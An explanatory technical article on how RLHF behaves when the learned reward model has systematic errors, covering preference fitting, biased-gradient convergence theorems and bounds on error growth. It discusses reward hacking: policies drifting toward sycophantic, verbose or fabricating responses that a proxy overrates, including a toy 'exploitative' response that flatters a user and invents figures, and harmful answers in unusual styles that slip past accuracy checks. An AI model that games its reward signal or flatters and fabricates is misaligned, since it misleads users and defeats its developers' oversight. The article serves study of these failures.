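# Where RLHF converges when the reward signal is systematically wrong

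## What does RLHF optimise, and when is a reward error systematic?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It suits tasks, such as giving useful advice, for which nobody can write down a scoring rule but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect these judgements, fit a second model that predicts them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the second model. The score approximates what people want. Where the two differ, training optimises the score, so the language model's final behaviour depends on the kind of errors in the score.

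### From comparisons to a training objective

OpenAI's researchers laid out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons (36 for a ranking of nine answers) and used them to train a reward model to predict which answer in a pair people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

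We write x for a prompt and y for a response. The language model is a policy π, which gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning starts from a supervised model, called the reference policy π_ref.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r*(x, y) and lets the gap between two scores fix the odds:

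P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal scores each win 50% of comparisons. A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores r̂ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only score differences, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. It also treats disagreement between labellers as chance. If labellers reliably favour longer answers, the fit cannot separate that preference from a preference for quality, so r̂ rewards length too.

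It is doubtful that one number per response can capture what people want. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Analyses of reward error nevertheless assume a true reward r*, the score that the designers want to maximise. Experiments use a trusted "gold" model or an exact checker in place of r*. The fitted score r̂ is the proxy reward, and the reward error is e = r̂ − r*.

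Developers then freeze the reward model, so that its parameters stay put while the policy trains. They can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models. Against the frozen scores, training maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. (InstructGPT's main version also had a term for ordinary pretraining text, which does not matter here.) The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. Sample responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference did, and average. The unit is the nat. A policy that always gave a response to which the reference assigns probability 0.001 would sit at ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. The coefficient β is the price per nat. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement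 Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, many codebases for training reasoning models with automatic checkers now switch this penalty off. In RLHF proper, Lambert still counts it as the most popular restraint as of 2026.

The training itself works by policy gradient. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the response more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. In symbols, the expected update direction for the reward part of the objective is

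E[r̂(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move along the estimated direction at each update. In practice developers subtract a baseline from the score, for instance the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This cuts the scatter of the updates and leaves their average alone, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses: probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every response up equally moves nothing.

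### Which errors average out

Put r̂ = r* + e into the policy gradient and it splits in two:

E[r̂ · ∇log π] = E[r* · ∇log π] + E[e · ∇log π]

The first term is the gradient that the designers want. The second is the gradient bias b.

Suppose each query to the reward function draws a new, independent error with mean zero for every response. Then b = 0 and the expected gradient is correct. Individual updates still vary around it, but not in any consistent direction, and averaging over N independent scores reduces this variation by a factor of √N.

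Now suppose the error is a bonus c that goes only to responses of a certain kind, such as those over 300 words or those that flatter the user. If the policy gives such responses with probability p, the average error is c·p, and b is c times the gradient of p. On average, each update therefore pushes the policy towards more responses of that kind. A larger batch only makes the estimate of this push more precise. A bonus shared by all responses to a prompt would drop out, as a baseline does, so only differences in error between responses matter.

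Random error does not always have zero mean. An automatic checker that marks answers 0 or 1 can only score a correct answer too low or a wrong answer too high. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which studies training against such checkers, therefore calls an error random if, once the true reward is known, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. If it depends on either, the error is systematic, and the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

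Random errors in this wider sense can shrink the gradient, but they do not turn it towards any particular kind of response. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ⁻, the average score is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7·r*. The constant doesn't affect the reward gradient, which keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its length. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude from a mathematical model of this case that random flips mainly change the speed of learning, as long as the checker does better than chance. (Below chance, the factor multiplying r* is negative and training lowers the true reward.) With a KL penalty, the flips also change the optimum, because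 they shrink the reward but not β. The effect is the same as raising β by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Someone who knows the two error rates can undo the shrinkage by rescaling the scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows, for one common policy-gradient algorithm, that the corrected reward has the right average but a larger variance.

The definition also suggests a test. Egashira and colleagues point out that a checker's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates stay constant during training if its errors are random, but can change with the policy if they are systematic. The test requires access to the true reward, so they used arithmetic problems. They built some checkers that accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword, and others that rejected correct answers written in a particular format. Both errors are systematic, but the first rewards a habit unrelated to arithmetic, while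 the second only leads the policy to write its answers differently. Gupta and Joshi add that a false acceptance is exploitable only if the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Many systematic errors in RLHF begin with the labellers. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), verbosity, formatting habits and a bias towards the response with the better opening. Verbosity is the easiest to see. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, and picking the best of 16 by reward-model score raised the average to 570. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so the increase alone does not measure the error. Adding judges does little to correct a bias they share. Gupta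 and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading AI judges overlap so much that together they amount to about two independent votes.

### How label noise becomes fixed error

Labellers also get tired, misread responses and click the wrong button. These errors would be random and average out over thousands of policy updates if a person scored each response during training and made mistakes independently each time.

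In RLHF, the labellers finish before the policy starts to train. Their random mistakes affect the parameters of the reward model, which is then frozen, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same wrong score every time. Because the error is now a function of the response, it is systematic for the policy even though no labeller was biased. More policy updates cannot average it out; only collecting more labels before fitting the reward model could have done that.

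*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. Under Bradley–Terry, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the best-fitting reward model puts the third response infinitely far above the first, because widening the gap always makes the recorded outcome more probable. A policy trained on this reward model without a KL constraint converges to the third response and gets a true reward of zero. If the first response had won the comparison, the estimated gap would still be infinite, but in the right direction.

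Zhu and colleagues note that with enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, so the risk is in responses that the dataset covers thinly. But even unlimited labels would not remove all fixed error. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the network generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the fit is at best a good approximation on the kind of responses it was trained on.

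A real reward model is a neural network and does not keep a separate score for each response, so a wrong label can spread to similar responses or be outweighed by correct ones. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so fixed errors scattered over answers without any pattern would affect it much like random noise. Training can pick up only the errors that many responses share.

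Experiments suggest that fitted noise takes this harmful form. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on rewards learned from comparisons and corrupted the comparisons in several ways, including flipping each label with probability 0.1. With noise, the reward models remained highly accurate on held-out comparisons, but the performance of the trained policies fell sharply. Reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were fitted to less data. Held-out comparisons come from the same pool as the training data, so they can miss errors that only appear once the policy has moved away from that data.

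Experiments with language models give similar evidence. *AlpacaFarm* flipped some of its simulated annotators' labels at random, so the errors favoured no kind of answer. Policies trained on these labels, like those trained on human labels, improved at first and then got worse as optimisation continued, a pattern known as overoptimisation. The decline did not appear with a single, highly consistent GPT-4 annotator. That annotator differed from the noisy pool in more than noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, but a separate run with random flips alone also seemed to show the decline. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mislabelled 25% of their comparisons and fitted five reward models to the same data. Even when they used the average of the five scores to pick the best of many sampled responses, heavy selection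 led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels, though not with clean ones.

A quarter of labels is a realistic figure. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and InstructGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic label-error detector over public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. The high figures probably include differences of taste as well as mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues also argue that label noise is uneven from the start, because ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorise this noise.

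### A problem with three responses

A toy problem with a single prompt is enough to follow such an error through training. A user asks whether a business plan is sound. Response A is an ordinary, noncommittal reply. Response B is good and points out the plan's main flaw. Response C is exploitative, flattering the user and making up figures to support the plan.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward r* | Proxy reward r̂ | Reward error e |
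|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (good) | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (exploitative) | 0.001 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The proxy is exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C. Ordinary labelling could easily produce this error. C appears about once in a thousand samples, so a dataset might contain only one comparison between C and A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller prefers C in that comparison with probability 0.27, even though C's true reward is lower.

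The usual checks would not reveal much either. Under the reference policy, the average true reward is 0.098 and the average proxy reward is 0.101, so the mean error is 0.003. The proxy correctly orders 98.9% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy. The error of 3 on C is present from the first update, and how much probability C gains by the end depends on β and on how long training runs.

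## What happens to gradient methods when the gradient is biased?

Policy-gradient training is a form of stochastic approximation, which uses noisy measurements of a quantity to search for a point where its average is zero. Here, that quantity is the gradient. Reward error makes the measured gradient wrong on average as well as noisy, and there are theorems on how far from its target the search can end as a result.

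### Why shrinking steps remove noise but not bias

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, founded the subject. One of their applications was dose testing, where each trial shows only whether a subject responded. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose a little after each response and raises it after each non-response:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(½ − yₙ)

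Here yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 otherwise, and aₙ is the step size. Robbins and Monro proved that the dose converges to the right one if the step sizes meet two conditions. In the modern form, which Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024) give in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, these are

Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞

The choice aₙ = 1/n meets both.

Because the first sum is infinite, the search can travel any distance, so a bad first guess does no lasting harm. The second condition limits the noise. If each measurement has independent noise of variance σ², step n adds a variance of aₙ²σ². With aₙ = 1/n, all the steps add at most about 1.64σ², and those after the thousandth add only about 0.001σ². The pull towards the target is proportional to aₙ rather than aₙ², so its total is unlimited and it gradually removes the noise from earlier steps.

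A constant bias in the gradient contributes to each update in proportion to the step size aₙ, just as the true gradient does. Suppose someone measures a length repeatedly, and after the nth measurement moves their estimate towards it by 1/n of the gap. The estimate is then the running average of the measurements. Random errors average out, but if the ruler reads 0.5 too high every time, the estimate converges to the true length plus 0.5. Another schedule of step sizes would lead to the same wrong answer, because the bias has moved the point at which the average update is zero.

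### Following the average update

The ODE method (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation) makes this argument general. Write θ for the policy's parameters. Optimisation papers minimise a loss, so let f be minus the true objective; this flips the sign of the gradient bias b but not its size. When the steps are small, the parameters barely move over many updates, the noise in those updates largely cancels, and the parameters follow the average update. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), which credits the method to Ljung, treats the averaged iteration as a step-by-step approximation to a differential equation. With a biased gradient, that equation is

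dθ/dt = −(∇f(θ) + b(θ))

With a bias b in the gradient, training stops where ∇f + b = 0. At the true optimum ∇f is zero, so training stays there only if b is also zero there.

The approximation is close over any fixed stretch of training, but the error bound typically grows exponentially with the length of the stretch, so long-run behavior needs a separate argument. Benaim (1996) showed that, under classical assumptions, the iterates end up in a set that the differential equation maps into itself, whatever the equation's dynamics. This set can be a resting point or a cycle. Cycles are possible for a general biased update because ∇f + b need not be the gradient of any function.

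When the reward model is frozen, RLHF's biased policy gradient is the exact gradient of a proxy objective that uses r̂ in place of r*, so the resting points are the stationary points of that proxy. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) lists three ways to measure a bias: the distance between the true and the shifted optimum, the largest gap between the two objectives, and the size of the gradient error. For a frozen reward model, the gap between the objectives at a given policy is the average reward error under that policy.

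### How much error remains

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, put numbers on the remaining error for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a step of size η against a measured gradient g. They split the measurement into three parts:

g = ∇f + b + n

The noise n has mean zero and an average squared length of at most σ². (Their full model also lets the noise grow with the gradient, which changes little here.) The bias satisfies

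‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ²

The constant m, which must be below 1, allows for bias that shrinks with the gradient, and ζ allows for bias that remains at the optimum.

The random checker errors described earlier, which shrank the reward gradient to 70% of its length, cause the fading kind of bias. Without a KL penalty, the bias is −0.3∇f, which gives m = 0.09 and ζ = 0. A bonus for flattery, however, still pushes towards flattery when the true gradient is zero, so ζ is positive.

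The main step of the proof is a descent lemma, a bound on how much one update changes the loss. It assumes that f is L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance in parameter space. For η ≤ 1/L, smoothness bounds the average change in f by

−η⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + (η/2)‖∇f + b‖² + η²Lσ²/2

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. When one multiplies this out, the terms that mix ∇f and b cancel:

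(η/2)(‖b‖² − ‖∇f‖²) + η²Lσ²/2

So an update is guaranteed to lower the loss on average only while ‖∇f‖² exceeds ‖b‖² + ηLσ². This condition cannot hold once the true gradient is shorter than the bias.

Putting in the bound on ‖b‖² and adding up over T updates gives

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ [2F₀/(ηT) + ηLσ² + ζ²] / (1 − m)

where F₀ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum at the start. This limits the slope where training ends up, but not the loss. To limit the loss, Ajalloeian and Stich add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*), where f* is the minimum loss. Under this condition a point with a small gradient must also have a loss close to the minimum. The excess loss after T updates is then at most

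(1 − ημ(1 − m))ᵀF₀ + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(2μ(1 − m))

The first term shrinks geometrically during training. The other two, noise and bias, make up the error floor. Smaller steps reduce the noise term, and so do larger batches, which lower σ². Neither affects the bias term. Later theorems have the same structure. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), for example, the bias term does not depend on the number of iterations, the step size or the batch size.

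Smaller steps also make bias matter more relative to variance. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) applies such a bound to preference training of reasoning models and compares gradient estimates by their squared bias plus ηL times their variance. If ηL is 0.01, a bias of length 0.1 adds as much to this sum as a noise variance of 1.

### A quadratic example

Take f(θ) = θ²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and for which L = μ = 1. The update is

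θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(θₜ + b + nₜ)

With b = 0 and noise of variance 1, the parameter eventually fluctuates around 0 with variance η/(2 − η), and the average excess loss is half of that. With no noise and b = 0.5, the parameter converges to −0.5, where the excess loss is 0.125, whatever the step size.

| Step size η | Excess loss, noise only | Excess loss, bias only | Excess loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|
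| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.125 | 0.1513 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.1275 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.1253 |

At η = 0.1, the theorem's noise term is 0.05, about twice the actual figure. Its bias term, ζ²/(2μ), is exactly 0.125. A smaller step makes the parameter settle more slowly and more precisely, but still on the wrong value.

The starting point determines whether the true loss rises during training. With η = 0.1, b = 0.5 and no noise, a run that starts at θ = 10 passes the true minimum after about 29 updates. The true loss is then almost zero, but it rises to 0.125 as the parameter approaches −0.5, which is a one-dimensional example of overoptimisation. A run that starts at −10 approaches −0.5 from the other side and never reaches the true minimum, so its true loss falls throughout.

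Shrinking the step size towards zero would bring the values in the table's noise column to zero and leave its bias column unchanged. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026), a study of training on incomplete data, proves this for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed quadratic. When the size of step t is proportional to 1/t, the remaining error is on the order of the squared bias.

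Ajalloeian and Stich tested their predicted error floor on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with a learning rate of η = 0.01, adding a constant of 0.001 or 0.1 to every gradient. The smaller bias made no visible difference when the noise had variance 1, but it determined where the loss levelled off when there was no noise. Noise in a training run can therefore mask a bias that shows up only after someone lowers the learning rate or enlarges the batch.

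Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter using past gradients. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues, 2024) proves similar bounds for Adagrad and RMSProp, two relatives of Adam. In the paper's least-squares test with Adagrad, the effect of a constant bias never went away. When the bias shrank as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of updates, the loss fell as fast as it did without bias.

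### When a bounded bias does unbounded damage

Ajalloeian and Stich show that no proof can lower the floor without further assumptions. They construct a bias that always has the largest size their model allows. With this bias, ‖∇f‖² equals ζ²/(1 − m) wherever the average update is zero. This value is exactly the bias term in the bound on the gradient. A particular bias may do less harm than this worst case. For instance, if b is zero at the true optimum, training can stay there.

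Without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition there may be no floor at all. Ajalloeian and Stich use the Huber loss, which is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out:

h(x) = x²/2 + ½ for |x| ≤ 1, and h(x) = |x| for |x| > 1

The slope of the loss h is never steeper than 1. With a constant bias of −2, the measured gradient is h′(x) − 2. This equals −1 to the right of x = 1, so every update there with step size η moves x further right by η and raises the loss by η. The iterates diverge for any positive step size. There is no resting point, because h′(x) would have to equal 2 there.

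The bound on the gradient still holds in this example, because the squared slope is 1 and the bound allows 4. But it doesn't limit the loss, since a straight line has the same modest slope however large the loss gets. On the quadratic, the gradient grows with distance from the minimum and eventually balances any fixed bias.

*Analysis of gradient descent methods with non-diminishing, bounded errors* (Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar, 2016) turns this difference into a requirement that, far from the origin, the rescaled updates lead back towards a bounded region. If this holds and the step sizes meet the two Robbins–Monro conditions, the iterates stay bounded, and they converge to any chosen neighbourhood of the minima provided the gradient errors are small enough. The Huber loss fails the requirement because its gradient does not grow with distance.

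### More general theorems

Most objectives have many stationary points and do not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, allow for this. They let the steps shrink to zero and split the gradient error into a part that the steps average out and a part that lasts, whose eventual size we call B. Their guarantees depend on how smooth f is:

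- If f merely has a locally Lipschitz gradient (one without sudden jumps), the iterates end up close to where an unbiased run could end up. The distance goes to zero with B, at no stated rate.
- If f has more derivatives than it has parameters, the final gradient is at most a constant times a power of B. The power depends on both numbers.
- If f is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, the final loss is within a constant times B of its value at some stationary point. The parameters are within a constant times Bʳ of a stationary point, for some r between 0 and 1.

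The second case is of little use for a model with billions of parameters. The third is more realistic, since networks built only from smooth functions are analytic, but the exponent r is unknown. On the quadratic above, a bias of 0.01 moves the resting point by 0.01. On the flatter function θ⁴/4, the slope is θ³, so the same bias moves it by 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.22. Small biases can therefore move the parameters a long way along flat directions, and the flatness of a large model's objective is hard to predict.

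Tadić and Doucet apply their theorem to a policy-gradient method that discounts the influence of earlier actions by a factor λ to reduce noise. This introduces a bias of order 1 − λ, and the objective ends within a constant times 1 − λ of a stationary value. The designer chooses this bias and can shrink it by moving λ towards 1, but no such parameter controls reward error.

All these guarantees assume that the iterates stay bounded, which Karandikar and Vidyasagar call a very strong assumption. They give a recursion whose iterates can grow without limit even as the bias fades to zero, though the recursion's average update already points away from the target.

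*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and allows average updates that are not the gradient of any function. This is useful for RLHF because practical algorithms clip and rescale their updates. With steps proportional to 1/√k at update k, the average squared update after n updates is of order c₀ + log n/√n, where c₀ measures the bias. As n grows, the second term goes to zero and only the bias term remains.

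The most general framework of this kind is in Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, which compares eight earlier sets of assumptions and finds many of them unrealistically strong. Its replacement has two parts. The average update must point sufficiently downhill, up to a fixed slack c:

⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ a‖∇f‖² − c

(The constant a is b in the paper.) The average squared length of g must also stay below a limit that can grow with the loss and the gradient. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the floor then contains a term c/(μa), which again does not depend on the step size. The assumptions of Ajalloeian and Stich correspond to a = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2. With these values, the new bias term is ζ²/(μ(1 − m)), so the more general result doubles the original term.

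### Which assumptions fit language models?

It is doubtful that a single smoothness constant L holds for all weights, because the layers of a network multiply one another's outputs, so the gradient can change faster as the weights grow. But the descent lemma only requires an L that holds around the path training takes, so this is probably the least serious problem.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is much harder to defend. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, a good one with true reward 1 and a bad one with true reward 0. Training adjusts the logit, the logarithm of the odds of the good response. If that response has probability p, the gradient has length p(1 − p). At p = 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001, although the policy misses almost all of the available reward. The condition holds there only if μ is at most about 0.0000005. With ζ = 0.01 and m = 0, the bias part of the floor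 is then about 100, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

Divergence is less severe in the same example. If the proxy ranks the two responses in the wrong order and there is no KL penalty, the logit goes to minus infinity, much as x does with the Huber loss. The policy still converges, though to the bad response, and the true reward cannot fall below 0.

The requirement that m be below 1 can fail even in the three-response problem from the previous section. Suppose training adjusts one logit per response. At the reference policy, the bias is only about 3% as long as the gradient of the true reward. Later, the ordinary response A has almost disappeared, and nearly all the probability is on the good response B and the exploitative response C. The true reward is 2 points higher for B than for C, while the reward error is 3 points higher for C. The bias is then 1.5 times as long as the true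 gradient and points the opposite way, so with ζ = 0, m would have to be at least 2.25.

One can avoid this by setting m to 0, but ζ must then bound the whole bias at every policy that training might reach. For a real language model, that requires bounds on both the reward error and ∇log π, which is a sum over all the tokens of a response and can grow with the response's length. The three-response problem has such a bound, but measurements at the start of training would badly underestimate it. The bias has length 0.004 at the reference policy and about 1.06 at its largest, when C and one of the other responses each have probability one half.

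## How does reward error grow as the policy leaves its training data?

In the three-response problem, the gradient bias grows from 0.004 to 1.06 even though the proxy reward stays fixed. It grows because the policy changes, and the policy determines how much the error on each response counts.

### From reward error to gradient bias

The gradient bias b is the average of e · ∇log π over the current policy's own responses. An error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, so one can subtract the prompt's average error ē:

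b = E_π[(e − ē) · ∇log π]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

‖b‖ ≤ SD_π(e) · √(E_π‖∇log π‖²)

where SD_π(e) is the standard deviation of the error among the policy's responses to the same prompt.

At the reference policy of the three-response problem, with one logit per response, the standard deviation of the error is 0.095 and the gradient factor is 0.42. Their product gives a bound of 0.040, ten times the actual bias. When the good response B and the exploitative response C each have probability one half, the two factors are 1.5 and 0.71, and the bound of 1.06 equals the actual bias. Between these two policies, the standard deviation grows sixteenfold, while the gradient factor less than doubles.

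The bias shrinks again if C takes nearly all the probability, because almost every response then has the same error. A small gradient bias late in training can mean that the policy has finished exploiting the proxy.

### Training moves towards overrated responses

Training favours responses with high proxy reward, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The policy therefore picks up overrated responses more often than underrated ones, whereas a policy that moved at random would pick up both equally often. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats the relevant accuracy as an exponentially weighted average over reference responses.

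Suppose the weights are exp(s·r̂). As s increases, the average error changes at the rate

Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*)

with both terms taken under the current policy. The variance is never negative, so the average error rises unless the proxy underrates good responses, relative to bad ones, strongly enough to offset it. In the three-response problem the rate is 0.006 at the reference policy and 0.75 at an even split between B and C.

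Policy gradient takes time to find a rare error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed training with very small steps, a single prompt and no KL penalty. With one logit per response, each logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average proxy reward)

At the reference policy, this is 0.089 for B and 0.0019 for C, so B's logit rises 47 times as fast even though C has the higher score. Training therefore improves the true reward at first.

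Shang and colleagues also proved that if the proxy is wrong only about improbable responses, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, for a limited time. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. If the proxy has an error of 1 on responses with a total probability of 0.001, then at time 0.5 the two policies can differ by at most 0.07 in the probability they give to any set of responses. At time 1 the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

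Some reward errors help. Policy gradient can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre response that the policy produces often, and a proxy reward that scores this response too low moves the policy away from it.

### Why the bias outlasts the true gradient

The bounded-bias theorems assume that the gradient bias b satisfies ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ² with m below 1. But when the bias comes from reward error, there is no reason to expect it to shrink along with the true gradient ∇f. The true gradient comes from differences in true reward among the policy's responses, and training reduces these differences as the policy stops producing the worse responses. If the remaining responses are equally good, any difference in their proxy rewards is error.

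For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, one of which flatters the user. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the proxy adds a bonus of 0.2 for flattery. The reference policy is already optimal, and the true reward and the KL penalty both have zero gradient there. The gradient bias for a single logit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Because the true gradient is zero, no value of m can cover this bias, so ζ must be at least 0.05. The condition therefore fails at the first update, before the policy has moved.

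### Two bounds on the error after the policy moves

Suppose the average squared error under the reference policy is known. How large can the average error be under another policy?

One answer uses the probability ratio w = π/π_ref. The average error under π equals the average of w·e under π_ref, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_ref[e²])

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of w² under the reference, minus 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound for RLHF and allows the prompts to change as well as the policy. The first factor is the product of a part for prompts and a part for responses, so if these are 2 and 3, the bound allows the training error to grow sixfold. The bound requires that χ² is finite and that the policy produces nothing that has zero probability in the reward model's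 training data. The error distribution can have any shape. But Tang and colleagues point out that developers typically cannot observe E_ref[e²], because preference labels do not reveal the true reward.

A second bound uses the KL divergence, which RLHF already tracks. It assumes that the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number t,

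log E_ref[exp(t(e − E_ref[e]))] ≤ t²σ²/2

A standard inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, then gives

t · (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2·KL)/σ, leaves

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

The table compares the bounds in two cases. In the first, the three-response problem, the probability of C rises while the probabilities of A and B stay in the same ratio, and σ is 0.81, the smallest value that meets the condition. In the second, the error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 under the reference policy, and the new policy shifts the mean to 2.

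| Case | KL (nats) | Actual average error | Chi-squared bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at 1% | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C at 10% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| C at 50% | 2.76 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Normal error, mean shifted to 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 1,490 | 2.00 |

The chi-squared bound is almost exact when all the error sits on one response that has become much more likely. It is useless when the errors are normally distributed, because 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). At a KL of 10 nats, the bound multiplies the training error by at least 148.

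The KL bound grows slowly with distance, but σ can be much larger than the typical training error. If C were a thousand times rarer, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy would fall from 0.095 to 0.003, while σ would fall only from 0.81 to 0.57. Improving average accuracy on the training data may therefore barely tighten the bound. Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution may have no valid σ.

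Both bounds limit the average error, but the gradient bias depends on its spread. The chi-squared argument can also bound the average of e², but it then requires the average fourth power of the error under the reference policy, which gives rare large errors even more weight.

### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how bad the outcome can be when a reward model is accurate on its training data. It measures the outcome by regret, which is the policy's shortfall from the best possible true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

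If the data cover every possible response, some ε is small enough to make them safe. For one prompt and no KL penalty, the sufficient condition comes to

ε < L · (smallest response probability in the data) / √2

where ε is the average absolute error divided by the range of the true reward. In the three-response problem, guaranteeing a regret below one half would require an error below 0.00035. The actual figure is 0.0015, and the policy that maximises the proxy always gives C, the worst response. For a language model, whose least likely responses have minuscule probabilities, no achievable training error would meet the condition. The condition is also close to necessary, since Fluri and colleagues show that it is tight up to a factor of √2.

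They also prove a converse. If some bad policy uses only responses with a total probability below ε in the data, a reward model can overrate those responses and still pass the accuracy test. Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary English but almost none with every space replaced by a cat emoji, so a high score for that style barely affects the training error. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, no data distribution is safe. For ε = 0.01, a hundred separate styles of harmful answer would be enough.

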